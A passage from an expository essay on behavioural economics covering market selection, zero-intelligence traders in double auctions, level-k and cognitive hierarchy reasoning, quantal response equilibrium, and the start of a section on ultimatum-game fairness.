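Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this defence in a 1953 essay on method. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions about the things it is meant to explain, not by how realistic its assumptions are. A theorist who supposes that an expert billiard player calculates the angles will predict his shots well, even if he does no such calculation. Friedman thought that firms likewise act as if they had worked out their most profitable price.

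Richard Thaler objected in 1980 that Friedman's theory describes how experts behave. A billiard player has seen the results of thousands of shots, but few people buy a house or choose a pension often enough to learn from their mistakes. Friedman thought that firms act like experts because a firm that did not come close to maximising its profit would probably not stay in business for long.

Armen Alchian had argued in 1950 that selection of this kind works even if nobody is aiming at anything. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where there will still be traffic, although none of the travellers planned ahead. For firms, the argument runs:

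1. Firms do business in different ways, and some of these come close to maximising profit.
2. Each firm keeps to its way of doing business long enough for the results to matter.
3. Firms that earn more grow, and firms that lose money shrink or close.

Conclusion: After a while, most business is in the hands of firms that act as if they maximised profit.

Market selection, like the replicator dynamic, cannot spread a method that nobody uses. Selection also has very little effect when a firm finds the best price by luck and changes it the next month, as Sidney Winter pointed out in the 1960s.

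In Lawrence Blume and David Easley's 2002 model, market selection favoured firms that maximised profit when firms could grow only by reinvesting their own profits. When firms could also borrow, it sometimes did not. Even without borrowing, the economy did not always approach an efficient allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Prices shift as some firms grow and others shrink, so the methods that selection favours keep changing.

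In financial markets, selection can work against maximisers. Suppose traders can bet on a fair coin that pays three times the stake for heads and nothing for tails. A dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so a trader who wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything each time, and the first tails ruins him. Another trader always stakes a quarter of her wealth, out of habit. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.75, so one of each leaves her 12.5 per cent richer. She ends up with more money than he does, although he has consistent preferences and correct beliefs and her habit requires neither.

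Blume and Easley had shown in 1992 that rational traders can lose out in this way in markets where everyone saves at the same rate. In their 2006 model, traders chose how much to save. If everyone was equally patient and could insure against every event, wealth eventually went to the traders with the most accurate beliefs. Without full insurance, traders with mistaken beliefs could prosper. Friedman's conclusion therefore holds in some markets, but competition alone does not guarantee it.

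### Consumers who choose at random

Gary Becker showed in 1962 that, even without selection or maximising, consumers can buy less of a good on average when its price rises. Suppose that each consumer has $100 to spend on bread and other goods, that bread costs $1 a loaf, and that she picks at random from all the combinations that use up her money. Every quantity from 0 to 100 loaves is equally likely, so the average is 50. If the price rises to $2, nobody can afford more than 50 loaves, and the average falls to 25. Whatever the price, these consumers spend half their income on bread on average, so with income I and price p they buy an average of I/(2p) loaves.

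Part of the fall occurs because more expensive bread makes everyone poorer. But the average purchase still falls if each consumer gets an extra $50, just enough to keep buying 50 loaves at $2 each and $50 worth of other things. She can then afford at most 75 loaves, and the average is 37.5, down from 50.

Individual consumers do not follow this pattern reliably. When the price doubles without compensation, one in four buys more bread than before. Among 10,000 consumers, however, the average will almost certainly be within one loaf of 50 before the rise and within half a loaf of 25 after it. Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", a line that Tubaro (2009) quotes in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*

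The consumers' mistakes do not cancel out in Becker's model. Consumers who knew what they wanted might spend a twentieth of their income on bread, but these consumers choose at random and spend half on average. Averaging removes the random variation between them, and demand falls because the price rise shifts the whole range of affordable purchases downwards. The model therefore predicts the direction of the change but not its size. Its demand curve also cannot be used to estimate how much buyers benefit from a purchase, one of the main uses of a demand curve, because random purchases contain no information about that.

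### Traders with zero intelligence

Becker's consumers take the price as given, but in a double auction, which many stock exchanges use in some form, the traders set prices themselves. Any buyer can announce a bid, and any seller an asking price, at any time. When a bid meets or exceeds an asking price, the two trade at whichever price was announced first. Niu and Parsons (2018) explain in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* that this game is so hard to solve because, at every moment, a trader would have to work out the best offer from everything that has happened so far and the time remaining.

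Economists usually compare a market's results with the competitive equilibrium, the price at which buyers want to buy exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. The standard model assumes that nobody can influence prices, everyone maximises, supply equals demand, and everyone has perfect information (Farmer and Geanakoplos 2008, *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics*). Vernon Smith's laboratory markets, published in 1962, came close to this equilibrium although the traders had very little information. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, describes one with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each of whom knew only what a unit was worth to them or cost them. The equilibrium was six units at $2.00. In the first period they traded five units, the first at $1.70 and all below $2.00, and over the next four periods they moved steadily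 closer to the equilibrium.

A market can perform well even when its traders follow a very simple rule, as Shyam Sunder and Dhananjay Gode discovered when Sunder was teaching a course on program trading. Sunder recounts in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (2022) that his students had written trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote a single line of code that made random offers but never one that would lose money. A market of twelve copies of this program did about as well as a market of students, and they spent months looking for an error in their software.

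Efficiency measures how well a market does by taking the actual gain from trade as a share of the largest possible gain. In an example from Tubaro, buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers have five units that cost them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. At a price between 5 and 6, the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs, and together they gain 24 − 9 = 15, the largest possible total. The prices they pay do not affect this total, since they only move money from buyers to sellers. If all five units change hands, the gain is only 30 − 25 = 5, so efficiency is 33 per cent.

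Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared three kinds of trader in five markets with different values and costs. The unconstrained programs picked any whole number from 1 to 200 with equal chances. The constrained programs did the same, except that buyers never bid above their value and sellers never asked for less than their cost. Neither kind remembered anything or looked at what others did. The third kind of trader was business students. The programs traded for 30 seconds a period and the students for four minutes. Niu and Parsons reproduce the average efficiencies, in per cent:

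| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained programs | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Constrained programs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Students | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

The constrained programs averaged 98.7 per cent efficiency and the students 97.6 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure rather than from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

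The no-loss rule is not enough by itself. Tubaro points out that her five units could all change hands without a loss if the buyer at 10 bought from the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 7, and so on. The auction makes this very unlikely. If sellers pick asking prices of up to 20, a random bid from the buyer at 10 meets a random asking price from the cheapest seller 21 per cent of the time, and one from the most expensive seller less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The units that bring the largest gains therefore tend to change hands first.

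The same process pushes prices towards equilibrium within a period. Once the two buyers with the highest values have bought from the two sellers with the lowest costs, the only remaining trade in which neither side loses money is between the buyer who values the good at 6 and the seller whose cost is 5. Its price must lie between 5 and 6, which is within the equilibrium range. The market can still be inefficient, because the buyer with a value of 4 may trade in place of the buyer with a value of 6, which reduces the total gain from 15 to 13.

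### What the random traders leave out

Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. If every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more units for sale than buyers, competition should bring the price down to $50. Random sellers never ask for less than $50 and usually ask for more, so the average price must be above it. Cliff and Bruten's own programs, which adjusted their profit margins in response to recent offers and trades, behaved much more like people. But people do not always reach equilibrium in such markets either. Niu and Parsons report that in one of Smith's experiments, where all sellers had the same cost, prices settled somewhat above the predicted level.

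In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the random traders' prices do not converge in any useful sense. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in simulations of the constrained programs and 1.70 among people who had already traded for five periods. The programs' range of prices narrows during each period, but they have no memory of earlier periods, so the range is just as wide at the start of the next. The median standard deviation was 1.74 in a simple model whose traders use past offers to estimate how likely a new one is to be accepted. Stable prices therefore seem to require some learning, though far less than perfect reasoning.

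Their other objection concerns the no-loss rule, which Gode and Sunder described as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A budget constraint would let a buyer with $100 bid $90 for something worth $80 to her, but the no-loss rule forbids it. Market organisers do not know what goods are worth to each buyer, so to enforce the rule they would have to question buyers, search them and confiscate any extra cash. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule describes the traders' own behaviour. Theorists call this individual rationality, which means refusing any trade that would leave one worse off.

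Tubaro agrees that the no-loss rule is not a budget constraint, but adds that avoiding losses is much less demanding than maximising. Sunder still maintains that the rule is so weak that it hardly differs from requiring traders to settle their accounts. This defence works well for dealers, since one who keeps paying $90 for goods that he can resell for $80 will run out of money, but poorly for consumers, who can go on overpaying for as long as their income lasts.

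Other assumptions also help the random traders. Gode and Sunder's sellers had to sell their cheapest unit first and their buyers had to buy their most valuable one first. Tubaro notes that this rule already gives the traders sensible priorities. The programs could also replace a bad offer with a new random one any number of times. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when traders cannot do this, refusing losses no longer ensures efficiency, and learning raises efficiency sharply. Duffy describes an experiment by Paul Brewer and colleagues in which new units replaced those already traded, so that the range of possible prices never narrowed. Prices then tended to converge when people traded, but not when the random traders did.

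The claim about efficiency holds up better than the claim about prices. Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had already proved in 1975 that, under weak conditions, people who propose random trades, but never ones that make them worse off, will reach an efficient allocation. In a simulation by Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), random traders exchanging two goods also ended up very close to an efficient allocation, but not at the competitive equilibrium. The constrained traders have no beliefs about one another and never best-respond. They only need to know what a unit is worth to them and refuse to trade at a loss.

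Clever traders can even make a market less efficient. In 1990, the Santa Fe Institute held a double-auction tournament for 30 programs. The winner, written by the economist Todd Kaplan, waited while others negotiated and took the deal when a bid and an asking price came close. Niu and Parsons describe later simulations in which the more profitable programs became more common. Kaplan's program spread at first, as Alchian's argument about selection predicts, but efficiency fell when most traders were waiting for somebody else to negotiate.

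### When a few can move everyone

Random traders do not respond to one another, but in most real markets some people do, and the result depends on the direction of their response. Choices are strategic substitutes if a player wants to do less of something when others do more of it, and strategic complements if she wants to do more. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed in 1985 that players who respond rationally have a disproportionate influence on the result when choices are substitutes, and that the other players do when choices are complements.

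Suppose many farmers each decide how many tonnes of wheat to grow. The more the others grow, the lower the price, so if the average is A tonnes, a farmer's best response is 190 − 0.9A tonnes. Suppose also that many shops each set a price. A shop can charge more when its rivals do, so if the average price is A dollars, its best response is 10 + 0.9A dollars. In both games, everyone choosing 100 is a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose one farmer in five and one shop in five choose 150 out of habit, while the rest know the average and best-respond to it.

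If the responsive shops charge r, the average is 0.2 × 150 + 0.8r, so r = 10 + 0.9(30 + 0.8r), which gives r = 132. The same calculation for the farmers gives 95:

| | Farmers (substitutes) | Shops (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual choice | 150 | 150 |
| Choice of those who respond | 95 | 132 |
| Average | 106 | 136 |

If everyone else had stayed at 100, the average would have been 110 in both games, 10 above the equilibrium. The responsive farmers cut that gap to 6 by growing less, while the responsive shops widen it to 36 by raising their prices along with the others. Although four shops in five are rational and have correct beliefs, the equilibrium for a market of rational shops predicts their prices poorly. Even if only one shop in twenty were stuck at 150, the average would be 117. The farmers also lose more from habit. Habitual farmers are 55 tonnes from their best response,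 while habitual shops are only $18 from theirs, so the farmers have more reason to notice their mistake.

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested this on people in an experiment published in 2008. Participants set prices in groups, and the experimenters announced a change in the money supply that should have changed every price in proportion. The groups moved to the new equilibrium almost at once when prices were substitutes, but took a long time and lost earnings on the way when prices were complements. With substitutes, participants looked ahead to the new equilibrium when they forecast one another's prices. With complements, their forecasts stayed close to past prices, and expecting others to adjust slowly gave them good reason to do the same.

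In a 2006 article in *Science*, Colin Camerer and Fehr used the distinction to explain when economic man is a good guide to a group's behaviour. Ordinary goods markets mostly involve substitutes. If some buyers pay too much, the price rises, other buyers cut back and sellers offer more, which helps to explain why Smith's markets worked so well. Markets for assets that people can resell are different, because a buyer who expects others to overpay has a reason to overpay too. Duffy describes laboratory markets for an asset with known average dividends, in which prices rose far above the value of those dividends and then crashed, at least among inexperienced traders. He and Utku Ünver reproduced such bubbles with nearly random programs whose offers depended partly on the previous period's average price.

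The guessing game, in which everyone tries to name a fixed fraction of the average guess, is also a game of complements. To win, even a perfect reasoner who has worked out the equilibrium must therefore estimate how far the other players will reason.

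## Limited reasoning about other players

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins a prize. If the others guess at random, they will average about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is 22. If they all expect that and guess 22, the best guess is about 15, and so on. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

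Common belief in rationality leads to the same number. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so a rational player will not guess higher. Players who expect everyone to reason this way will not guess above 44.4, and each further layer of belief lowers the limit.

### Guesses in the laboratory and in newspapers

The economist Rosemarie Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play four rounds for a prize of 20 German marks a round. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), the average opening guess was 36.73 when the target was two-thirds of the average. Nobody guessed 0, and one player in ten guessed above 67. Almost half of the guesses were close to 33 or 22, which are one and two steps of reasoning from 50. With an average of 36.73, the target is about 24, so a player who stopped after two steps and guessed 22 would have done much better than one who solved the game and guessed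 0. Kindness can't explain the high guesses, because the prize is the same size whoever wins it.

Guesses fell over the later rounds, but the players did not seem to reason more deeply. Nagel counted steps of reasoning from the previous round's average, and the most common depth was still two steps. If everyone took two steps each time, the average would fall from 36.7 to 16.3, then 7.3, then 3.2. A group can therefore approach the equilibrium even if nobody in it reasons all the way there. Nagel thought learning from experience explained the later rounds better than deeper reasoning.

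In 1997, three publications invited their readers to play with a fraction of two-thirds. They had a week or two to think, and the prizes included two business-class tickets from London to New York or Chicago. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, analysed about 7,900 entries:

| | Average guess | Winning guess |
|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (Britain) | 18.91 | 13 |
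| *Expansión* (Spain) | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The most popular guesses were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. Readers who guessed the equilibrium lost in all three contests. The averages were lower than Nagel's, but the reason is unclear because the readers differed from her participants in several ways: they had more time, could consult each other and had chosen to take part. The *Financial Times* also gave an example in which 20 won, which may have lowered its readers' guesses.

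### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Nagel's explanation is a level-k model, a type that she and, separately, Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson developed in the mid-1990s. In these models, a level-0 player does not think about the others and either picks at random or takes the most obvious action. A level-1 player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to the belief that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. A theorist has to specify how level-0 players act and what share of people is at each level.

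Level-k players are consistent and can calculate perfectly, but their beliefs are odd. A level-3 player thinks that everyone else is at level 2 and that nobody is at level 1. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong changed this in their cognitive hierarchy model of 2004. If f(h) is the true share of level-h players, a level-k player thinks that the share is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

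for every level h below her own, and that nobody is at her level or above. The shares follow a Poisson distribution, f(h) = τ^h e^(−τ) / h!, where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer, Ho and Chong recommended a τ of 1.5.

In the guessing game, level-1 players guess 33.3 in both models. At τ = 1.5, there are one and a half times as many level-1 as level-0 players, so a level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks that 40 per cent of the others are level 0, guessing 50 on average, and 60 per cent are level 1, guessing 33.3. She expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model. A level-3 player guesses 23.9 instead of 14.8. Even the deepest reasoners in the cognitive hierarchy guess about 22, because they know that most people stop early. The average guess across the whole population is about 33.5, not far from what Nagel observed.

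### The 11–20 game

Someone who guesses 33 may have taken one step from 50, or may just like the number. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, tried to remove this ambiguity with a game that makes the steps as obvious as possible. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who does not think about the other player will presumably request 20, so level 1 requests 19, level 2 requests 18 and level 3 requests 17.

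In equilibrium, every request that players use must be worth 20, since 20 is certain. Requesting 19 is worth 19 + 20 × P(20), so the probability of 20 must be 5 per cent. Requesting 18 is worth 18 + 20 × P(19), so the probability of 19 must be 10 per cent, and so on down to 15. These are the equilibrium percentages, the choices of 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University, and what each request would earn on average against those students:

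| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Average earnings | under 18 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

About three quarters of the students requested 17, 18 or 19. When they explained their choice afterwards, almost all of them described step-by-step reasoning, although those who requested 17 did so less often. Only one student described a fourth step. The most profitable request was 17, so the students who stopped after three steps did better than anyone who went further.

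When Arad and Rubinstein fitted the level-k model, they estimated that 32 per cent of choices were random and that the rest came from levels 0 to 3 in shares of 5, 13, 39 and 43 per cent. The model predicts that 0.68 × 43 + 3.2, or 32 per cent, of players will request 17, and it matches the other main frequencies equally well. This close fit is weak evidence for the model, which has four adjustable numbers to match four main frequencies.

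In the cognitive hierarchy model, level-0 players choose at random. The model has one adjustable parameter, τ, which Arad and Rubinstein estimated at 2.36. At that value, a level-3 player believes that 16 per cent of the others are at level 0, 38 per cent at level 1 and 45 per cent at level 2. She expects 26.4 shekels from requesting 17 and 26.0 from requesting 18, so she narrowly prefers 17. Level-4 players also request 17. The model predicts that 23 per cent of people will request 19, 27 per cent 18 and about a third 17. The predictions for 17 and 18 are close to the real figures, but the prediction for 19 is nearly double the real figure.

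Each further step in this game costs a shekel, which might be why players stop. In another version, every number from 11 to 19 paid 17 shekels for certain, so further steps were free. The 53 students who played it took fewer steps than players of the original game, and 40 per cent chose 19. Arad and Rubinstein concluded that people stop because they do not expect others to go further. They also suggested a limit on reasoning itself, since most people lose track of a sentence with four layers of thoughts about thoughts, and a full description of a level-4 player's reasoning has four.

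### Errors that depend on their cost

McKelvey and Palfrey made the opposite assumption in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium, players are right about how often the others choose each action, but they make errors when they respond, and costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual logit form, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(λu(a)) / Σ e^(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over all her actions b. The number λ measures her precision. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows her choices approach best responses. In equilibrium, every player responds in this way to the others' actual probabilities.

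In the changed pennies game, where Row wins 3 if both coins show heads, let p and q again be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads. Heads is worth 6q − 2 more than tails to Row and 2 − 4p more than tails to Column. With only two actions, the formula becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(6q − 2))) and q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2 − 4p))).

At λ = 1 the solution is p = 0.60 and q = 0.40. Substituting 0.60 into the equation for q gives 1/(1 + e^0.4) = 0.40, and substituting 0.40 into the equation for p gives 0.60 again. At λ = 3, p is 0.55 and q is 0.35, and as λ grows further they approach the Nash values of 1/2 and 1/3. Row therefore plays the action with the big prize somewhat more often than in the Nash equilibrium, where Row plays both actions equally often.

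In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001), Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt took ten games in which people play close to equilibrium and changed the payoffs of each so that people no longer did. One was matching pennies, in which each player won either 80 or 40 cents. About half of the Row players chose each action, as the equilibrium predicts. When one of Row's prizes was raised from 80 cents to $3.20, 96 per cent of Row players chose the action that could win it, although in equilibrium Row would still choose each action half the time. Column players avoided the side with the larger prize 84 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium prediction of 87.5 per cent.

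Quantal response equilibrium predicts the direction of the change, but no single λ can produce these numbers. Given how Columns played, Row's better action was worth only 11 cents more than the other, so a choice rate of 96 per cent implies a λ of about 0.28, with payoffs measured in cents. Column's better action was worth 37 cents more than the other, so a choice rate of 84 per cent implies a λ of about 0.05.

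### The traveller's dilemma

Goeree and Holt's best-known contradiction is a version of the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu invented in 1994. An airline has lost identical objects belonging to two travellers, and each traveller separately claims between 180 and 300 cents. The airline pays both travellers the lower claim, but adds R for the one who made it and deducts R from the other. If both claim 300, either could get 299 + R by claiming 299 instead. The other would then do better with 298, and so on down to 180. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whether R is 5 cents or 180 cents.

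When R was 180, close to 80 per cent of Goeree and Holt's students claimed 180. When it was 5, about the same proportion claimed 300. The size of R matters to anyone who is unsure what the other traveller will do. Suppose he will claim either 300 or 180. If R is 5, claiming 300 pays 300 if he claims 300 and 175 if he claims 180, while claiming 180 pays 185 or 180. Claiming 300 is then better if the chance that he claims 300 is more than 1 in 24. If R is 180, claiming 300 pays 300 or nothing, and claiming 180 pays 360 or 180, so the low claim is better whatever he does.

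Game theorists do not always claim the minimum either. When Tilman Becker and colleagues asked members of the Game Theory Society to play a version with claims from 2 to 100, only three of the 51 entrants submitted 2. Since the entrants knew the equilibrium, this suggests more about what they expected of other players than about their ability. But Arad and Rubinstein point out that undercutting takes money from the other traveller, so a player may also refrain out of kindness. In their own game, undercutting costs the other player nothing.

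### Where the reasoning starts

Level-k predictions depend on what level 0 does, so a researcher who picks level 0 after seeing the data can fit many different results. Goeree, Louis and Zhang complain that this has the flavour of "doing theory with a dummy variable". In the experiment for *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game* (2016), they put the numbers from 11 to 20 into ten boxes in a row, with 20 always on the right. A player gets the bonus for choosing the box immediately to the left of the other player's. In the most extreme arrangement, the order from left to right is 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, and then 20.

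If level 0 chooses 20, level 1 should choose the box beside it, which now contains 11, and 19 becomes the choice of level 9. Yet many people chose 19 or 20. Players who took at most three steps in the ordinary game probably did not take nine in this one. The simpler explanation is that choosing 19 instead of 20 gives up only one point and might win 20 more.

The conclusion changes if level 0 picks at random. Level 1 then chooses 19, which has an expected payoff of 21. Nobody can undercut 19 because it is in the leftmost box, so level 2 chooses 20. These are the two boxes that people chose. In the ordinary game, the random and obvious versions of level 0 lead to the same choices at every higher level, so data from that game could not have shown which was right.

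Goeree, Louis and Zhang estimated several models on the ordinary game and used them to predict choices in five other arrangements. They scored the predictions from 0, for assuming random choice, to 100, for reproducing the actual frequencies. Level-k models scored between 17 and 60, depending on level 0 and the kind of error. Quantal response equilibrium scored 79 and noisy introspection scored 81. In noisy introspection, players reason in levels, but each level makes errors and expects the level below to make them too. When the researchers asked players what others would do, 87 per cent of the answers spread the others over three to seven boxes, whereas a level-k player would expect everyone to be in the same one.

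One way to answer the criticism is to find out what people think level-0 players do. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, put 72 students into pairs who shared their winnings. Each student suggested a choice and wrote one message to persuade their partner, which gave the student a reason to explain their thinking. In the guessing game, the average suggestion was 36.56, almost the same as Nagel's figure three decades earlier. The 35 students whose messages revealed a starting point expected unthinking players to average 57.6. The 11 students who showed no strategic reasoning averaged 49.8, a difference that chance could explain.

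The level-0 assumption did worse in the extreme box game. Of the 31 students with no strategic reasoning, only 12 chose 20 and eight chose 19, and the other students' expectations of them matched neither the assumption nor these choices. This partly supports the level-k model, because it suggests that the anomaly comes from assuming the wrong level 0. But researchers would then have to measure level 0 in each game before predicting anything.

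### Does a person have a level?

Of the same 72 students, Wang and colleagues placed 11 at level 0 in the guessing game and 31 in the box game, so at least 20 students changed level. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber had found in 2015 that a person's estimated level in one family of games did not predict their level in another. Knowing which of two people reasoned further in one family did not help predict which would reason further in the other. People are not very consistent within a game either. When Goeree, Louis and Zhang gave people the same choice three times without feedback, about a quarter chose the same box every time and another quarter chose a different one each time.

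A defender of the model can reply that a player's level depends on the situation and is not a fixed ability. On Arad and Rubinstein's interpretation, people stop where they expect others to stop, so they should reason further against opponents they think are cleverer. Students in the centipede game did something similar when they faced chess players. This reply makes the model more plausible, but it also makes a player's level in one game a poor guide to their level in the next.

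### What quantal response equilibrium rules out

Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok made a more fundamental criticism of quantal response equilibrium in 2008. The model assumes that each player adds a random shock to the payoff of each action and then takes the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one particular distribution of shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved that if theorists may choose the distribution, the model can reproduce any behaviour in any game, even under fairly strong restrictions.

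Suppose that action A is worth half a unit less than action B, but a player chooses A nine times in ten. Random shocks to her payoffs would produce this behaviour if the shock to A were +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, and B had no shock. The shock to A averages zero, so it does not look like a hidden preference for A. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the theorist has restricted the shocks beforehand.

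In 2005, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed such a restriction, requiring that a player always choose a better action more often than a worse one. In the changed pennies game, Row must then show heads more than half the time if q is above 1/3 and less than half the time if q is below it. Column must show heads less than half the time if p is above 1/2 and more than half the time if p is below it. Both conditions can hold only if p is at least 1/2 and q is between 1/3 and 1/2, which excludes eleven twelfths of all combinations of p and q. Goeree and Holt's pennies results satisfy the corresponding conditions for their payoffs, although no single λ fits them. The logit version is stricter still, but multiplying every payoff by ten changes its predictions, whereas ordinary theory treats the unit of payoff as arbitrary.

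### Predicting play in new games

A model with enough adjustable parameters will fit the games it was built for, so a better test is how well it predicts other games. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten earlier data sets containing 142 games and 13,863 choices. They estimated each model on nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest. In 82 per cent of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose, so they had to add random errors to the equilibrium to score it.

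Nash equilibrium still predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the data sets. Models with levels of reasoning beat models with payoff-sensitive errors on some data sets and lost to them on others. Stahl and Wilson's model has both and did best on the pooled data, which suggests that limited reasoning and payoff-sensitive errors are separate features of behaviour. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated τ at between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended 1.5. Taken literally, these estimates put more than half of all players at level 0. The cognitive hierarchy model can account for errors only by placing players at level 0, so some of these players had probably reasoned about their opponents and then made a mistake.

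In 2019, Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang used machine learning to improve the theory. They trained an algorithm on past experiments and examined the games in which it predicted correctly and the economic models did not. This led them to add risk aversion to level 1, which improved its predictions. They then collected choices in new, computer-generated games. The best predictions came from a hybrid in which the algorithm selected one of two economic models for each game.

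The largest study is *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024). They recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 Americans in 2,416 games, each with two players and two actions. Every participant played 20 games without learning the results. The researchers trained a neural network to predict choices directly from the payoffs and used it as the standard for other models. A model's completeness is 0 per cent if it predicts no better than random choice and 100 per cent if it predicts as well as the network:

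| Model | Completeness (%) |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24 |
| Level 1 with risk aversion and cost-sensitive errors | 82 |
| Level 2, with errors that vary by game | 96 |
| Levels and errors that both vary by game | 97 |

Fixed levels of reasoning and fixed error rates therefore explain most of what the network can predict, and letting errors depend on the game explains most of the rest. People responded less reliably to their own expected payoffs in complicated games, for example those that needed more steps of reasoning or had more unequal payoffs. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games. People took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure they had chosen well, although the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). The results cover only games with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, which excludes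 matching pennies, and no game paid more than 50 cents.

*ElementaryNet* (2025) tested whether people follow patterns in the payoffs without thinking about each other, as such accuracy might suggest. It used a neural network that provably cannot reason about an opponent. On its own, this network predicted much worse than GameNet, the leading network, but it did as well as GameNet once the researchers added players who best-respond to its predictions. So people's choices do reflect reasoning about others. Level-0 players may also be fairly sophisticated. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016), Wright and Leyton-Brown stress that nonstrategic players are not necessarily thoughtless, since they may look for the fairest outcome or the best worst case without asking what the other player will do.

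Researchers have begun to use the same models to study language models, the programs behind chatbots. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and concluded that each acts like a player whose level depends on its size and stays the same throughout a game. Teo also cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which advanced models guessed about 18 in the guessing game, compared with 37 for people. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, used levels to make a model's choices more like people's. They instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths, chose the mixture that best matched Arad and Rubinstein's students, and used it to predict the choices of 4,500 people in 1,500 new games. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.38 times as much probability as Nash equilibrium did and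 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy did. Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o both date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. According to Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Barak and Costa-Gomes found that people guess significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

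## Fairness, punishment and self-interest

Evidence of limited reasoning does not show whether people are selfish, because a player who stops after two steps of reasoning may still want only money. To test self-interest separately, an experimenter needs a choice that requires almost no reasoning about other people. The responder in the ultimatum game faces such a choice, because the proposer has already decided how to split the money. The responder can either accept her share or reject it, which leaves both players with nothing.

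Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. Proposers claimed about 65 per cent of the money for themselves on average, and some responders rejected offers that would have given them some money. By the time Güth and Kocher published *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* in 2013, researchers had run thousands of ultimatum games.

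### What responders refuse

In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (2004), Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused 16 per cent of the offers. The most common offer is half. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* that students refuse an offer of 20 per cent about half the time.

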